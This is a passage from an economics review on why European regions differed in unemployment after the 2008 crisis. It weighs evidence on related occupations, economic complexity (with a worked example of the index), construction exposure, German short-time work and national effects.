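Related industries nearby may also be no help if their firms are much more advanced. Landman, Ojanperä and colleagues (2021), in *The role of relatedness and strategic linkages between domestic and MNE sectors*, studied government-supported firms in Irish regions from 2006 to 2019. Irish-owned industries were less likely to disappear from a region if they were related to industries with both Irish and multinational firms, but more likely to disappear if they were related to industries with only multinationals, probably because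 the gap in know-how was too wide. Landman and colleagues measured whether industries survived, which is only indirect evidence about whether their workers found jobs.

### Unemployment in French commuting zones

The most direct European test is a French study by Joyez and colleagues, because they measured unemployment in 304 commuting zones, areas in which most people both live and work. They looked at related occupations as well as related industries. To measure how related 270 occupations were, they compared the number of workers who moved between each pair with the number expected given factors such as pay, education and local demand. A zone's occupational coherence is the average relatedness of its jobs, weighted by the share of workers in each occupation.

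When the financial crisis hit French labour markets in 2009, unemployment rose most in the most coherent third of zones. Between 2008 and 2009, it rose by 0.33 points more for each extra unit on the coherence index. Zones typically differed from the average by 0.69 units, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.2 points in the rise. By 2011 the coherent zones were close to the middle group again, and by 2014 they were doing better than less coherent zones. The least coherent zones had the smallest rise in 2009, but they had the highest unemployment both before and after the crisis.

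Between 2010 and 2015, unemployment rose by 1.26 points in the average zone. The rise was about 0.4 points smaller in a zone with coherence one standard deviation above average, more than making up for its worse start. The researchers controlled for the share of skilled workers, the size of the zone, how much its industries bought from one another, and how concentrated its jobs were in a few occupations. Zones that depended on fewer occupations had larger rises in unemployment. Having related occupations is therefore different from depending on a few, and the French results favour only the first, at least after the initial shock.

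Joyez and colleagues also measured industrial coherence, or how related a zone's industries are, based on workers' moves between industries, but found no significant link with the change in unemployment from 2010 to 2015. One explanation is that many skills belong to an occupation and can be used in several industries. An accountant or electrician at a car plant can also work in a hospital. Another possible explanation is that they took the relatedness of industries from an existing index by Neffke and Henning and did not calculate it from French data. Industrial coherence did help with a different kind of shock, increasing exposure to globalisation. In zones facing this shock, unemployment was less affected if the local industries were related, and people searched for jobs closer to home.

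These results do not prove that coherence caused the faster recovery. The researchers measured coherence in 2009, when the crisis had already begun to change the mix of jobs. To remove the effect of the crisis, they used only the part of each zone's 2009 coherence that its 2003 job mix predicted. But something else about these zones in 2003, such as the kind of firms they attracted, could still have led to both related jobs and a better recovery. The job mix also covers only full-time, year-round work in private companies, so it leaves out public employers, who may hire in a slump.

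American evidence is more favourable to relatedness during the recession itself. Moro and colleagues (2021) built a network for each US city linking jobs that need similar skills, and found that cities with better-connected networks had lower unemployment in the Great Recession. This is a useful second test of whether relatedness limits unemployment, but American employers can dismiss people more easily than most European ones, so lay-offs and rehiring may both happen faster there.

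Frenken and colleagues' own results, as Rocchetta, Iori and colleagues summarise them, favour the first view, because they link unrelated variety to slower growth in unemployment. This would be consistent with the French figures for 2009, when unemployment rose less in zones whose jobs were less related.

### Employment in European regions

The other European studies measure employment and use patents to measure relatedness. In *Technological Knowledge Spaces and the Resilience of European Regions*, Rocchetta, Mina and colleagues compared 212 NUTS 2 regions in the fifteen countries that made up the EU before 2004. Their outcome is the yearly growth in the number of employed people divided by the population, from 2004 to 2011. They chose it over unemployment because the unemployment rate also changes when people enter or leave the labour force. They then tested whether the effects of coherence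 and variety changed from 2009 onwards.

During the crisis, a region with one more unit of coherence (about one standard deviation) had employment growth 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points a year higher, on top of a small advantage it already had. For comparison, the crisis reduced growth in the average region by about 1.6 points a year. The benefit of coherence fell to about 0.2 points in a model that allowed neighbouring regions to affect one another. This is the more cautious estimate, because employment growth was strongly clustered geographically.

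The results for variety are weaker. In the main model, employment grew more slowly during the crisis in regions with greater total or unrelated variety of patents, while related variety made no significant difference. None of the three effects was significant in the model that included neighbouring regions. These results suggest that patent variety did not protect a region's employment, but they are too weak to show that it did harm.

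Coherence helped and related variety did not, although both are supposed to measure relatedness. Rocchetta, Mina and colleagues attribute the difference to the classification, which misses links between technologies in different branches. They also argue that coherent regions adapted by making small changes close to what they already did well, with a more focused set of skills, which is nearly an argument for specialisation.

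They illustrate the effect with pairs of regions that patent at a similar rate. Calabria, in southern Italy, became more coherent during the crisis, and its employment held up better than Crete's. This pair is not very persuasive, because Greece's crisis was much deeper than Italy's and Crete would probably have done worse anyway.

*Technological Coherence and the Adaptive Resilience of Regional Economies* (Rocchetta and Mina, 2018) avoids the problem of national differences by following employment growth within one country, in 134 smaller areas of Britain from 2004 to 2012. More coherent areas again did better in the crisis, as did areas with more patenting in high-technology fields. Total, related and unrelated variety had no significant effect, nor did a measure based on the Herfindahl index. The arrival of new firms, which people often credit with creating jobs after a recession, had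 no significant effect either.

The 2026 study by Rocchetta and colleagues covers 268 regions from 1981 to 2014, so it is mostly about ordinary years rather than recessions. The researchers used a panel vector autoregression, a set of equations in which each variable depends on last year's values of all the others. The four variables were employment growth, GDP growth, technological relatedness (measured as coherence) and unconventionality, which is high when a region patents in classes that rarely occur together. The researchers calculated what happens over ten years if one variable rises by one standard deviation.

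A rise in relatedness increased employment growth, but this effect disappeared within five years. The same rise lowered GDP growth by 0.3 points at first, and a smaller negative effect lasted for the full ten years. A rise in unconventionality had no significant effect on employment and raised GDP growth by 0.1 points at first and by more later. Regions may therefore have to choose between more jobs soon and more output later. The researchers argue this is because closely related ideas are easy to turn into work for the existing labour force but eventually run out, while unusual combinations are riskier but can open up new fields.

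The size of the effect on employment is doubtful. The study's text gives 0.85 points, which is very large when employment grew by about 1% a year on average. The study's equations imply about 0.2 points in the following year, and the effect in richer regions was only 0.1 to 0.15 points, so the true figure is probably closer to these smaller estimates.

The results also depend on the assumption that changes in technology can affect jobs and output in the same year, while jobs and output affect technology only later. The researchers tried two other orders for these effects and got similar results.

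The effect on employment was also limited to richer regions. A rise in relatedness increased employment growth in the half of the sample with higher GDP per head. In the poorer half, it had no significant effect on employment growth and initially cut GDP growth by 0.5 points. Most Greek regions are probably in the poorer half, so the benefit seems to be missing in some of the places where unemployment rose most after 2008.

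## The third view: complex economies have more to fall back on

Related technologies helped employment in Europe's richer regions but not in its poorer ones, perhaps partly because the regions do different kinds of work. Textile regions and aircraft regions can each have closely related industries, but far fewer places make jet engines than cotton shirts. On the third view, a region does better in a recession if it has capabilities that few other places have. These include skills, equipment, research institutes, specialised suppliers and ways of organising work.

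### Why rare capabilities might help

Pinheiro, Balland and colleagues argue in *The Dark Side of the Geography of Innovation* that complex activities combine many capabilities that are hard to develop and copy, so a region that has them keeps its advantage for some time. In a recession this should weaken price competition, which protects the region's prices more than the quantity it sells. If demand for plastic buckets falls by a fifth, every bucket factory has idle machines, and the factories undercut one another until some of them close. A maker of medical scanners has only a few rivals, so it can hold its price and survive on fewer orders. But its orders may fall just as much, or more, because a hospital can put off buying a scanner for a year or two.

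Employers also have more reason to keep staff who are hard to replace. Suppose an engineer has half the usual work during a slump, so the firm wastes half a year's pay for every year it keeps them. If recruiting and training a replacement would cost a year's pay, keeping the engineer is cheaper as long as the slump lasts less than two years. For a packer whose replacement would cost one month's pay, the limit is two months. Replacement costs give firms little reason to keep even engineers through a slump of five or six years, like those in Greece and Spain.

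Third, regions with many capabilities can enter new activities more easily. Pinheiro and colleagues studied which new industries and technologies were within reach of 283 European regions over about 15 years. Only the most economically advanced regions had the opportunity to move into highly complex activities. Poorer regions mostly had simple activities within reach, because those were close to what they already did.

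Tessarin, Boschma and colleagues (2026), in *Regional development traps in Europe*, followed occupations in 237 regions and found a similar divide. Almost all the regions that kept developing new and complex occupations were in northern and western Europe. Regions that had become complex tended to stay complex, while others often remained stuck. Neither study tested what happened to unemployment. New activities take years to grow, so this advantage should help a region's recovery more than its resistance.

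### How the complexity index works

César Hidalgo and Ricardo Hausmann introduced the index in 2009 to compare countries by their exports. Researchers have since applied it to regions, using jobs or patents. The calculation starts from a table in which X_ra is the number of jobs region r has in activity a.

The next step is to decide which activities each region is strong in. The usual test is revealed comparative advantage (RCA), the activity's share of the region's jobs divided by its share of all jobs:

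RCA_ra = (X_ra / Σₐ X_ra) / (Σᵣ X_ra / Σᵣₐ X_ra).

If RCA is 1 or more, the region counts as strong in the activity and M_ra is 1. Otherwise M_ra is 0. The diversity of a region, kᵣ, is the number of activities it is strong in. The ubiquity of an activity, kₐ, is the number of regions strong in it.

The table gives an example with three regions that have 100,000 jobs each. The figures are percentages of each region's jobs.

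| Activity | Region A | Region B | Region C | Average | Ubiquity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical scanners | 20 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| Aircraft engines | 20 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| Software | 20 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| Machine tools | 25 | 30 | 5 | 20 | 2 |
| Food processing | 15 | 55 | 80 | 50 | 2 |
| Diversity | 4 | 2 | 1 | | |

Region B has 30% of its jobs in machine tools, compared with an average of 20%, so its RCA is 1.5 and it counts as strong in that industry. Region A has 15% of its jobs in food processing, compared with an average of 50%, so its RCA is 0.3 and it does not count as strong.

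Diversity alone would miss how rare the activities are, and ubiquity alone would make an activity look sophisticated if it is rare for some other reason, such as a diamond deposit. The index therefore corrects each with the other, over and over. Start by giving each region its diversity as a score: 4, 2 and 1. Each activity then gets the average score of the regions that are strong in it, which is 4 for scanners, engines and software, 3 for machine tools and 1.5 for food processing. Each region's new score is the average for the activities it is strong in:

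- A: (4 + 4 + 4 + 3) / 4 = 3.75
- B: (3 + 1.5) / 2 = 2.25
- C: 1.5

Another round gives 3.56, 2.44 and 1.88. The scores move closer together with each round and would all end up at 3, but their distances from 3 keep the same proportions. The distances are 1, −1 and −2 at the start, 0.75, −0.75 and −1.5 after one round, and 0.56, −0.56 and −1.13 after two. These proportions are what the index measures. (In real data they usually take several rounds to settle.)

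The proportions can also come directly from an equation. Let

W_rr′ = Σₐ M_ra M_r′a / (kᵣ kₐ),

which measures how much region r's strengths overlap with those of region r′, with more weight on rare activities. The index is a set of scores that one round of averaging only shrinks:

λ · ECIᵣ = Σᵣ′ W_rr′ ECIᵣ′.

The scores are an eigenvector of W, and λ is its eigenvalue. In the example, the rows of W are (7/8, 1/8, 0) for A, (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) for B and (0, 1/2, 1/2) for C. The scores 1, −1 and −2 solve the equation with λ = 3/4. Giving every region the same score also solves it, with λ = 1, but does not distinguish between the regions, so researchers use the eigenvector with the second-largest eigenvalue. The scores −1, 1 and 2 are also a solution, so researchers choose the sign that generally gives diverse regions higher scores. They then subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation,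 which gives 1.34 for A, −0.27 for B and −1.07 for C.

In this example the index ranks the regions in the same order as diversity does, but the two rankings can differ. Suppose B and C were also both strong in timber and simple textiles. A and B would then both have a diversity of 4, and C would have 3. But the index would be 1.40 for A, −0.53 for B and −0.87 for C, because the strengths that B and C share are more common.

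### Problems with using the index for regions

RCA can make a large, varied city look as if it lacks ordinary capabilities. In the New York area, petrol stations employed 13,972 people in 2015, but this was such a small share of the city's jobs that their RCA was only 0.27 (Fritz and Manduca 2019, *The Economic Complexity of US Metropolitan Areas*). The usual test would therefore treat New York as lacking the ability to run petrol stations. To avoid this, Fritz and Manduca also counted an industry as present if it employed more than 50 people in the area.

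This solves one problem but favours big places, since almost any industry will employ 50 people in a city of several million. Los Angeles, New York, Chicago, Philadelphia and Boston had the highest scores. The average score was 1.39 in metropolitan areas and −0.65 in rural counties. A study that uses such an index may partly measure the effects of city size.

The index also depends on which places researchers compare. Du and Zaccaria (2026), in *Economic complexity at subnational level*, scored the complexity of the same products twice, once from data on regions within Brazil, China or Italy and once from the exports of countries around the world. The two sets of scores were practically uncorrelated, although a product should need the same capabilities whichever data a researcher uses. They conclude that researchers should not calculate the index from regional data and should use product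 scores from world trade instead. An index for all of Europe may have less of this problem because it compares regions in many countries, but they did not test this.

The European industry data are also coarse. Pinheiro and colleagues had 65 industries, while Fritz and Manduca used the most detailed American classification, with nearly a thousand, and their scores changed considerably when they used broader groups. Pinheiro and colleagues also left out some industries, such as accommodation and travel agencies, because these are overrepresented in poorer regions. There may be good reasons for this, but it makes the link between complexity and prosperity look stronger than it would with all industries included.

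### No direct test for European regions

No EU-wide study seems to compare the rise in unemployment after 2008 with a regional complexity index. *How do occupational relatedness and complexity condition employment dynamics* (2021), a study of Swedish labour markets, describes the effect of growing complexity on employment in a recession as "simply unknown". The claim that unemployment rises more in regions with less complex economies therefore rests on results for whole countries and on proxies, measures that should correlate with complexity but don't capture it directly.

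*Economic complexity and jobs* (Adam, Garas and colleagues, 2021) provides the main country-level evidence. It covers 33 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, from 1985 to 2008. It uses a version of the index based on each country's exports, corrected for how difficult each product is to export. The model allows for fixed differences between countries and for worldwide changes from year to year, so the estimate comes from countries whose complexity rose or fell relative to the others. It also includes inflation, imports, taxes on labour, unemployment benefits and several features of wage bargaining.

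Countries that became more complex had lower unemployment. A one-unit increase in the complexity index was associated with an unemployment rate 6.3 percentage points lower. The estimate rose to 9.4 points when Adam and colleagues allowed for the possibility that unemployment also affects complexity, using only the part of complexity predicted by its changes over the previous four years. This assumes that those earlier changes affect current unemployment only through current complexity, which is doubtful because a country that was building new industries three years ago may still be hiring for them.

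One unit is a very large difference, because the standard deviation of the index was only 0.46. A rise of one standard deviation corresponds to a fall in unemployment of about 2.9 percentage points on the first estimate and 4.3 on the second. (The study's text gives about six points for one standard deviation, but that is the effect of a whole unit.) Even these smaller figures look high. For people aged 15 to 24, the second method implies a fall of 15.5 points for one standard deviation, when average youth unemployment in the sample was 17%. A moderate change in exports is unlikely to nearly abolish youth unemployment, so the estimates probably include the effects of other changes that happened at the same time.

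In a simpler comparison of 70 richer and poorer countries, using averages for 1990 to 2010, unemployment was about 2.4 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of economic complexity. The direction is the same, but countries that export complex goods differ from others in many ways that a few controls cannot capture.

Adam and colleagues also ranked products by the average unemployment rate of the countries that specialise in them. Telecommunications equipment had one of the lowest averages, 5.5%, and coal had 9.2%, which fits the theory. Watches and clocks had the lowest average, 3.9%, but Switzerland is a leading exporter of watches, and its low unemployment has other causes as well. Crude oil also had a low average, 4.4%, though oil exports depend more on geology than on rare skills.

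For the claim about recessions, the study's most serious limitation is that it examines the level of unemployment, not its rise. The OECD data end in 2008, and the comparison of 70 countries uses only averages over two decades. The study also controls for the output gap, which is how far output is above or below its normal level, to remove most of the effect of recessions. A complex country could have lower unemployment in every normal year and still have a larger rise in a slump. The study supports the idea that complex economies have less unemployment, but it can't show that they resist recessions better.

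### Patenting and unemployment in 248 European regions

The study by Cappelli and colleagues, which uses patents, is the closest Europe has to a regional test. They measure the rise in unemployment as a log ratio with the sign reversed, and explain the differences between regions by what they call technological resistance, a region's record of keeping up patenting in bad years.

The researchers took each region's yearly number of patents from 1978 onwards and looked for downturns, periods of at least two years from a peak to a low point. A downturn's score is the percentage change in patents, so a fall from 200 patents to 150 scores −25. A region's technological resistance is its average score over all its downturns that ended before 2006, so the crisis could not affect it. The researchers then ranked the regions and divided them into five groups.

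| Rank by technological resistance | Average fall in patents (%) | Average unemployment resistance | Typical peak rate as a multiple of the 2007 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 13.5 | −0.29 | 1.3 |
| 51–100 | 24.1 | −0.42 | 1.5 |
| 101–150 | 40.4 | −0.47 | 1.6 |
| 151–200 | 74.3 | −0.58 | 1.8 |
| 201–248 | 99.8 | −0.66 | 1.9 |

Unemployment typically rose by about a third in the group whose patenting had held up best, and nearly doubled in the group whose patenting had held up worst.

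Education did not show the same pattern. The half of regions with the larger share of graduates had larger increases in unemployment, with an average resistance of −0.53 against −0.43 for the other half. Regions with many graduates and a poor patenting record had the worst results (−0.75), and unemployment there typically more than doubled. Regions with many graduates and a good patenting record averaged −0.41. Among regions with fewer graduates, those with a poor patenting record averaged −0.50 and those with a good one averaged −0.31.

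This fits poorly with the third view, since a region with many graduates should have more capabilities than one with few. One possible reason is that several countries with deep crises, including Ireland, Spain and Estonia, have many graduates, which would explain why the link with education disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between countries. Cappelli and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that graduates who lose their jobs take less skilled work and push other people into unemployment.

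The link with patenting remained after adjusting for countries, but it was only about half as strong. Suppose a region has an average share of graduates and its unemployment would otherwise peak at 12%. If its technological resistance were two standard deviations higher (66 points on the scale of 0 to −100), the predicted peak would be 9.4% in the model without countries and 10.5% in the model with them. This is still a useful difference, but it requires a very large gap in patenting.

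The benefit was also limited to regions that started with low unemployment. In regions with above-median unemployment in 2007, a good patenting record made no significant difference after the adjustment for countries. A good record reduced the rise in unemployment among men, young people and the long-term unemployed, but not significantly among women. Concentrated patenting went with larger rises in unemployment in the regions that started with low unemployment, which supports the case for diversification there, but with slightly smaller rises in the others.

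Technological resistance is only a rough proxy for complexity, because it measures how steadily a region patents, not how rare its technologies are. A region with one big company that patents steadily in a simple field could score well. In the group with the lowest resistance, patenting fell by an average of 99.8%, which means it stopped almost completely in each downturn. That can easily happen in a place that has only two or three patents in a good year, so this group consists mostly of regions that hardly patent at all. The researchers control for patents per head and GDP per head, but these regions may differ from the others in ways these figures don't capture, such as remoteness or dependence on tourism.

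After controlling for country, the study also found no significant effect from patents per head, which come closer to measuring a region's stock of know-how. Capital regions, which usually have the varied, knowledge-intensive economies that score high on complexity, had peak unemployment rates about 10% higher than otherwise similar regions. But richer regions, which are usually complex too, did better.

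### Evidence on jobs in Europe

Studies of European employment give mixed results. The Swedish study covers 72 local labour markets from 2002 to 2012 and calculates the complexity of 112 occupations from where people do them. Over the whole period, employment grew no faster in places that moved towards complex occupations than in others. After the 2008 crisis, though, it did grow faster in places that made this move. This fits the idea that complexity helps recovery, but the study measures changes in complexity during those same years, so places that were recovering well for other reasons may have been better able to attract complex work.

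Caldarola, Mazzilli and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Change, Employment, and Inequality in Europe*, found a less favourable result for whole countries. Between 2010 and 2018, employment grew more slowly in countries where workers shifted towards more complex industries. Caldarola and colleagues attribute this to complex industries needing fewer workers. As countries moved into them, low-paid jobs in the simplest industries disappeared. A shift to complex industries could therefore raise unemployment for a time, even if the jobs that remain are safer in the next recession.

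The OECD's *Forty years of productivity and labour market resilience in European regions* (2024) gives more support to the third view. It reports that regions with higher productivity (output per worker or per hour) before a recession lost proportionally fewer jobs and were more likely to regain their earlier level of employment, except in the COVID-19 recession. Complex regions tend to be productive, but so do regions with oil refineries or very large farms, so productivity, too, is only a proxy for complexity.

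*Knowledge, Jobs, and Unemployment in Regions*, by Davies, Santoni and colleagues, uses patents and finds a similar pattern in 272 European regions from 2011 to 2021. Regions with more patents had higher employment, and those whose research was concentrated in a few fields tended to have lower employment. These are correlations over a decade that was mostly a recovery, and successful regions can also afford more research.

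### Complex American cities in the Great Recession

The clearest evidence against the third view comes from the United States. Fritz and Manduca tested whether the complexity of 292 metropolitan areas at the start of the period explained their change in income per head between 2007 and 2009. More complex areas lost more income. Each extra unit on the complexity index was associated with a change about 1 percentage point worse, or 0.8 points worse after controlling for unemployment, manufacturing, population, education, unions and several other factors.

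The effect is modest. The average metropolitan area and the average small-town area differ by less than one unit of complexity (0.83). In 2007, an extra unit also went with an income per head about $2,275 higher. On an income of $40,000, an extra 1% loss would be $400, so the more complex area would still be well ahead. Complex areas showed signs of rebounding after 2010, but these depended on which controls the researchers included.

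The study measures income, not unemployment, and American figures for income per head include interest, dividends and rent as well as wages. Interest and dividends fell sharply in 2009, and rich cities receive more of both. Income per head could therefore fall more in a complex city than elsewhere even if its workers were no more likely to lose their jobs.

House prices are another possible explanation. Los Angeles, the most complex area, had a severe housing bust, and people whose homes lose value tend to spend less. But the bust was also severe in Las Vegas and inland Florida, which depend on tourism and construction. House prices could explain the result only if they generally fell further in complex areas, and the researchers did not control for them.

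Fritz and Manduca suggest that complex cities have closely linked industries, so trouble in one spreads to others. They cite a 2015 study by Shutters, Muneepeerakul and Lobo, which found that American cities with more tightly connected labour markets were less resilient in the recession. But Fritz and Manduca did not measure these links, and the evidence on their effect is mixed. In 2009, unemployment rose more in the French zones with closely related jobs, while Moro and colleagues found lower unemployment in American cities with better-connected jobs.

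City size alone is unlikely to explain the result, which held when Fritz and Manduca controlled for population. European evidence does not suggest that urban areas were generally more vulnerable either. *Regional Resilience across Europe*, a study of unemployment and GDP per head after 2008 in 207 regions across 22 countries, found that regions where a relatively large share of people lived in commuting areas were more resilient.

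Finance is the most plausible explanation, because the recession began there and the two industries that score highest on the American index are both financial. One of them is central banking, which is rare because the United States has only 12 regional reserve banks. Most of the other 18 industries in the top 20 are kinds of advanced manufacturing, which also suffered as companies postponed investment. Fritz and Manduca did not control for the share of finance, so we cannot confirm this from their results. If it is right, these cities suffered because they had specialised in some of the industries that this recession hit first, not because complexity made them fragile in general.

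## The fourth view: which industries and which country matter more than variety

The fourth view extends the explanation about finance in American cities to all regions. On this view, a region does badly if its particular industries collapse or if its country has a severe crisis, however varied or complex its economy is.

Some industries do much worse than others in a recession, but the simple version of the portfolio model assumes that all industries do equally well on average. Between 2008 and 2011, revenue in the EU's construction industry fell by 12%, while revenue in pharmaceuticals rose by 6.5%, according to Fratesi and Rodríguez-Pose in *The crisis and regional employment in Europe*. Two regions that were equally specialised in 2008 could therefore have had opposite experiences afterwards if they specialised in different industries.

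### Construction regions and factory regions

Spain and Ireland had housing booms before 2008. Crescenzi, Luca and Milio (2016), in *The geography of the economic crisis in Europe*, describe how mortgage lending pushed up house prices, living costs and wage demands. When the booms ended, well-paid building jobs disappeared and many households owed more than their homes were worth. Spain's coastal regions, which had grown rich by building and selling second homes, were especially exposed.

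Between 2007 and 2010, unemployment rose from 8.3% to 20.1% in Spain and from 4.6% to 13.7% in Ireland, but fell from 8.7% to 7.1% in Germany, according to Marelli, Patuelli and Signorelli's *Regional Unemployment in the EU before and after the Global Crisis*. Yet Germany had one of the largest falls in output among big economies in 2009, because world trade shrank and it depends on industrial exports. By 2011, no German region had fewer people in work than in 2008.

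A specialisation index would not have predicted this difference. Take two invented regions with the following percentages of jobs in each sector.

| Sector | Coastal region | Factory region |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 15 | 40 |
| Construction | 15 | 5 |
| Shops and hotels | 25 | 20 |
| Public services | 20 | 20 |
| Farming | 10 | 2 |
| Other services | 15 | 13 |
| Herfindahl index | 0.18 | 0.26 |

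The factory region is clearly more specialised. Suppose half the building jobs on the coast disappear and the factories lose a fifth of their orders. The coast then loses 7.5% of its work and the factory region 8%. Suppose also that unemployment was 8% in both regions. If all the builders who lost their jobs look for new ones, the coastal rate rises to 14.9%. If the factories mostly cut hours, so that only a tenth of the lost work turns into dismissals, the factory region's rate rises to only 8.7%.

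Marelli and colleagues tested how each industry affected the percentage change in the number of unemployed people between 2007 and 2010 in more than 200 regions. For each extra percentage point of jobs in construction, the number of unemployed people grew by about 10 percentage points more. This estimate fell to 6.6 points after they removed broad geographical patterns that their other variables did not explain, but it remained highly significant. On the lower estimate, if the number of unemployed people grew by 40% in a region with 8% of its jobs in construction, it would grow by about 73% in a similar region with 13%. The share of jobs in manufacturing had no significant effect on unemployment.

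Some kinds of manufacturing may have helped regions withstand the recession. In a study of 207 regions between 2008 and 2012, Brakman, Garretsen and van Marrewijk found that those with a large share of output in medium-high-tech industries, such as cars and machinery, were more resilient. These industries are common in Germany, so part of the link may come from how Germany handled the recession.

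### How short-time work keeps people in jobs

Short-time work is a scheme in which the state replaces part of the pay that workers lose when their employer temporarily cuts their hours. In Germany it is called *Kurzarbeit*.

Suppose a German factory with 1,000 workers loses a fifth of its orders. Instead of dismissing 200 people, the employer agrees with the workers' representatives that everyone will work four days a week. It reports this to the public employment agency, which checks that the lack of work is temporary and unavoidable. The employer then pays for four days. For the fifth day, the agency pays 60% of the lost take-home pay, or 67% if the worker has children. A worker without children who normally takes home €2,000 a month gets about €1,600 from the employer and €240 from the agency, a loss of 8%. When orders return, everyone goes back to five days and the factory does not need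 to recruit or train replacements.

The agency pays roughly the same either way. Paying 1,000 workers €240 each costs €240,000 a month. German unemployment benefit uses the same percentages, so 200 dismissed workers would each receive €1,200, also €240,000 in total.

The unemployment rate does differ, however, because statisticians count people on short time as employed. If the region has 50,000 active people, of whom 2,500 are unemployed, the dismissals would raise its unemployment rate from 5% to 5.4%, while short-time work would leave it at 5%.

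Short-time work weakens the link between specialisation and unemployment. The first two views assume that people lose their jobs and need other employers nearby. Workers on short time keep their jobs, so the scheme is most useful in places with few other employers.

Short-time work preserves jobs only if the orders come back. German exporters could expect foreign customers to return, but nobody expected Spain to resume building houses at the old rate. Spanish employers also had many workers on temporary contracts, whom they could easily let go. Marelli and colleagues therefore place Spain with Ireland, the Baltic states and the United States among the countries where employers cut jobs fast. Italy had a scheme similar to Germany's and extended it to workers whose hours had fallen to zero. The statistics still count these workers as employed, even if their jobs never come back.

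Short-time work probably does not explain all of Germany's success. Marelli and colleagues mention it alongside other cuts in working hours and firms' decisions to keep staff they did not currently need, without separating their effects. German unemployment had also been falling before the crisis, from 11.2% in 2005 to 7.5% in 2008. Beyer and Stemmer found that between 1986 and 2013 unemployment in the western German regions, the only German ones in their data, tended to move in the opposite direction to the European cycle.

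### Wage bargaining

Labour market rules may also affect how much specialisation matters in ordinary times. Longhi, Nijkamp and Traistaru (2005), in *Is Sectorial Diversification a Solution to Unemployment*, compared EU countries with different wage bargaining systems. In a centralised system, unions and employers negotiate for the whole country. They usually negotiate industry by industry in an intermediate system and firm by firm in a decentralised one.

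The relationship between specialisation and unemployment was stronger in countries with decentralised or intermediate bargaining than in those with centralised bargaining. Longhi and colleagues conclude that encouraging regions to diversify might reduce unemployment in the first group but make little difference in the second.

This result is surprising because centralised bargaining should make specialisation riskier. An earlier version of the research, *The Unemployment-Specialization Relationship under Collective Bargaining Constraints* (2004), points out that collective agreements in the EU impose the same wages in all regions of a country. If wages can't fall in a region whose main industry is in trouble, employers there should cut more jobs.

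One possible explanation is that workers accept a high risk of unemployment only in return for higher pay, as Diamond and Simon found in American cities. If pay is the same everywhere, workers have a reason to leave risky regions, and the gap in unemployment should narrow. But Europeans seldom move between regions, so the effect is probably small. Countries with centralised bargaining may also spend more on retraining, or make dismissals harder.

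The study measures the level of unemployment, not its rise in a recession, and it predates 2008, so it can't show whether bargaining systems affected what happened to specialised regions in the crisis. It does suggest that average results for all of Europe, such as the link Ezcurra found between specialisation and volatile unemployment, may hide large differences between countries.

### How much of the difference is national

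In Beyer and Stemmer's data, national movements account for nearly twice as much of the ups and downs in regional unemployment as region-specific ones. Between 1996 and 2007, regional rates became more alike only because the differences between countries shrank. After 2007, both the national and the region-specific differences grew. In Spain, unemployment rose relative to the European average in every region, which suggests a national cause. In Italy, unemployment in the south followed the national cycle closely, while unemployment in the north moved slightly against it.

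Another way to measure the national share is to add country dummies to a statistical model. These are variables that equal 1 for regions in a given country and 0 for all others. They give each country its own average, so the other variables have to explain only the differences between regions of the same country. In Cappelli and colleagues' study, adding country dummies raised the explained share of the variation in unemployment resistance from 62% to 93%. Fratesi and Rodríguez-Pose explained about 75% of the variation in employment growth between 2008 and 2012 with country dummies and a few regional variables, and all the dummies were significant.

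Crescenzi and colleagues looked for the national conditions behind such differences by measuring the yearly growth of output per head and of employment in 254 regions from 2008 to 2010. Regions did better if their country had a current account surplus, which roughly means that it received more from trade and income payments with the rest of the world than it paid out. A surplus larger by 1% of GDP before the crisis went with output growth about 0.3 percentage points higher each year. Countries with deficits, such as Spain, depended on foreign lenders, who became more cautious in the crisis.

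Regions in countries with more public debt also did slightly better, once Crescenzi and colleagues allowed for the difference between older and newer EU members. This is probably because the study covers 2008–10, when governments could still cushion the recession by spending more. The debt crisis then forced several of the most indebted countries to cut spending, and most of Greece's losses came after the study ends.

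### Comparing regions of the same country

If industries matter in their own right, regions with more vulnerable industries should do worse than others in the same country. Crescenzi and colleagues tested this by subtracting the national average from each region's figures. None of the four sectors (agriculture, manufacturing, construction and market services) then had a significant effect on output. Output growth was still about 1.2 points higher a year for every extra 10 points in a region's share of graduates, and regions that spent more on research did worse.

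The study did not repeat this test for employment, which depended more on a region's industries. In a model without countries or membership groups, employment growth was about 0.25 points a year lower for each extra percentage point of output from construction. Allowing for the difference between older and newer members, and then for euro membership, reduced the difference to 0.09 points, which was no longer significant. The effects of agriculture and manufacturing remained significant, although the study's conclusions stress agriculture and construction.

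Evidence from single countries shows that economic structure can matter, but less than differences between countries. In France, the advantage of closely related occupations was only about 0.4 points, while the change in unemployment between 2007 and 2010 differed by more than 13 points between Spain and Germany. The ifo Institute's *The Majority of German Districts Are Economically Resilient* (2021) finds that German districts with varied economies recovered faster from the 2008–09 recession, and that those relying heavily on manufacturing and services were particularly slow. This finding concerns economic recovery in general, so it doesn't contradict the small rise in German unemployment.

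These comparisons may underestimate how much industries matter, because country dummies remove any effect that a country's industries have on the country as a whole. When Spanish construction collapsed, banks lost money on property loans and the government lost tax revenue, so lending and public spending fell across Spain, including in regions that had built few houses.

Suppose that each extra percentage point in construction's share of a region's jobs adds 0.6 points to its unemployment rate, and that each extra point in the national average share adds another 0.8 points in every region, through the banks and the government budget. Country A has regions with 11% and 15% of their jobs in construction, and country B has regions with 5% and 9%. A study with country dummies compares only regions within the same country, so its estimate is 0.6. Without the dummies, the estimate is about 1.2.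 Both are below the full effect of a nationwide construction boom, which is 1.4 points of unemployment for each extra point in construction's share.

But the 0.8 might have nothing to do with construction. Country A might also have more temporary contracts, or a government that cut spending sooner. In that case 0.6 would be the right answer, and the estimate without country dummies would attribute the effects of labour law or spending cuts to construction. The data fit both explanations, so the two kinds of model give a range.

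A region's industries can also result from national conditions. Beyer and Stemmer note that interest rates in the euro area converged after the euro's introduction and that weaker countries in particular boomed. Cheap credit may therefore have led to both Spain's large construction industry and the debts that made its slump so long.

### Sheltered economies

Some regions may avoid recessions because much of their employment does not depend on the market. Fratesi and Rodríguez-Pose call these regions sheltered economies. They typically have many public employees or industries with little foreign competition. In a slump, their employers cut fewer jobs at first, though the protection may fail if the government runs out of money, as happened in Greece.

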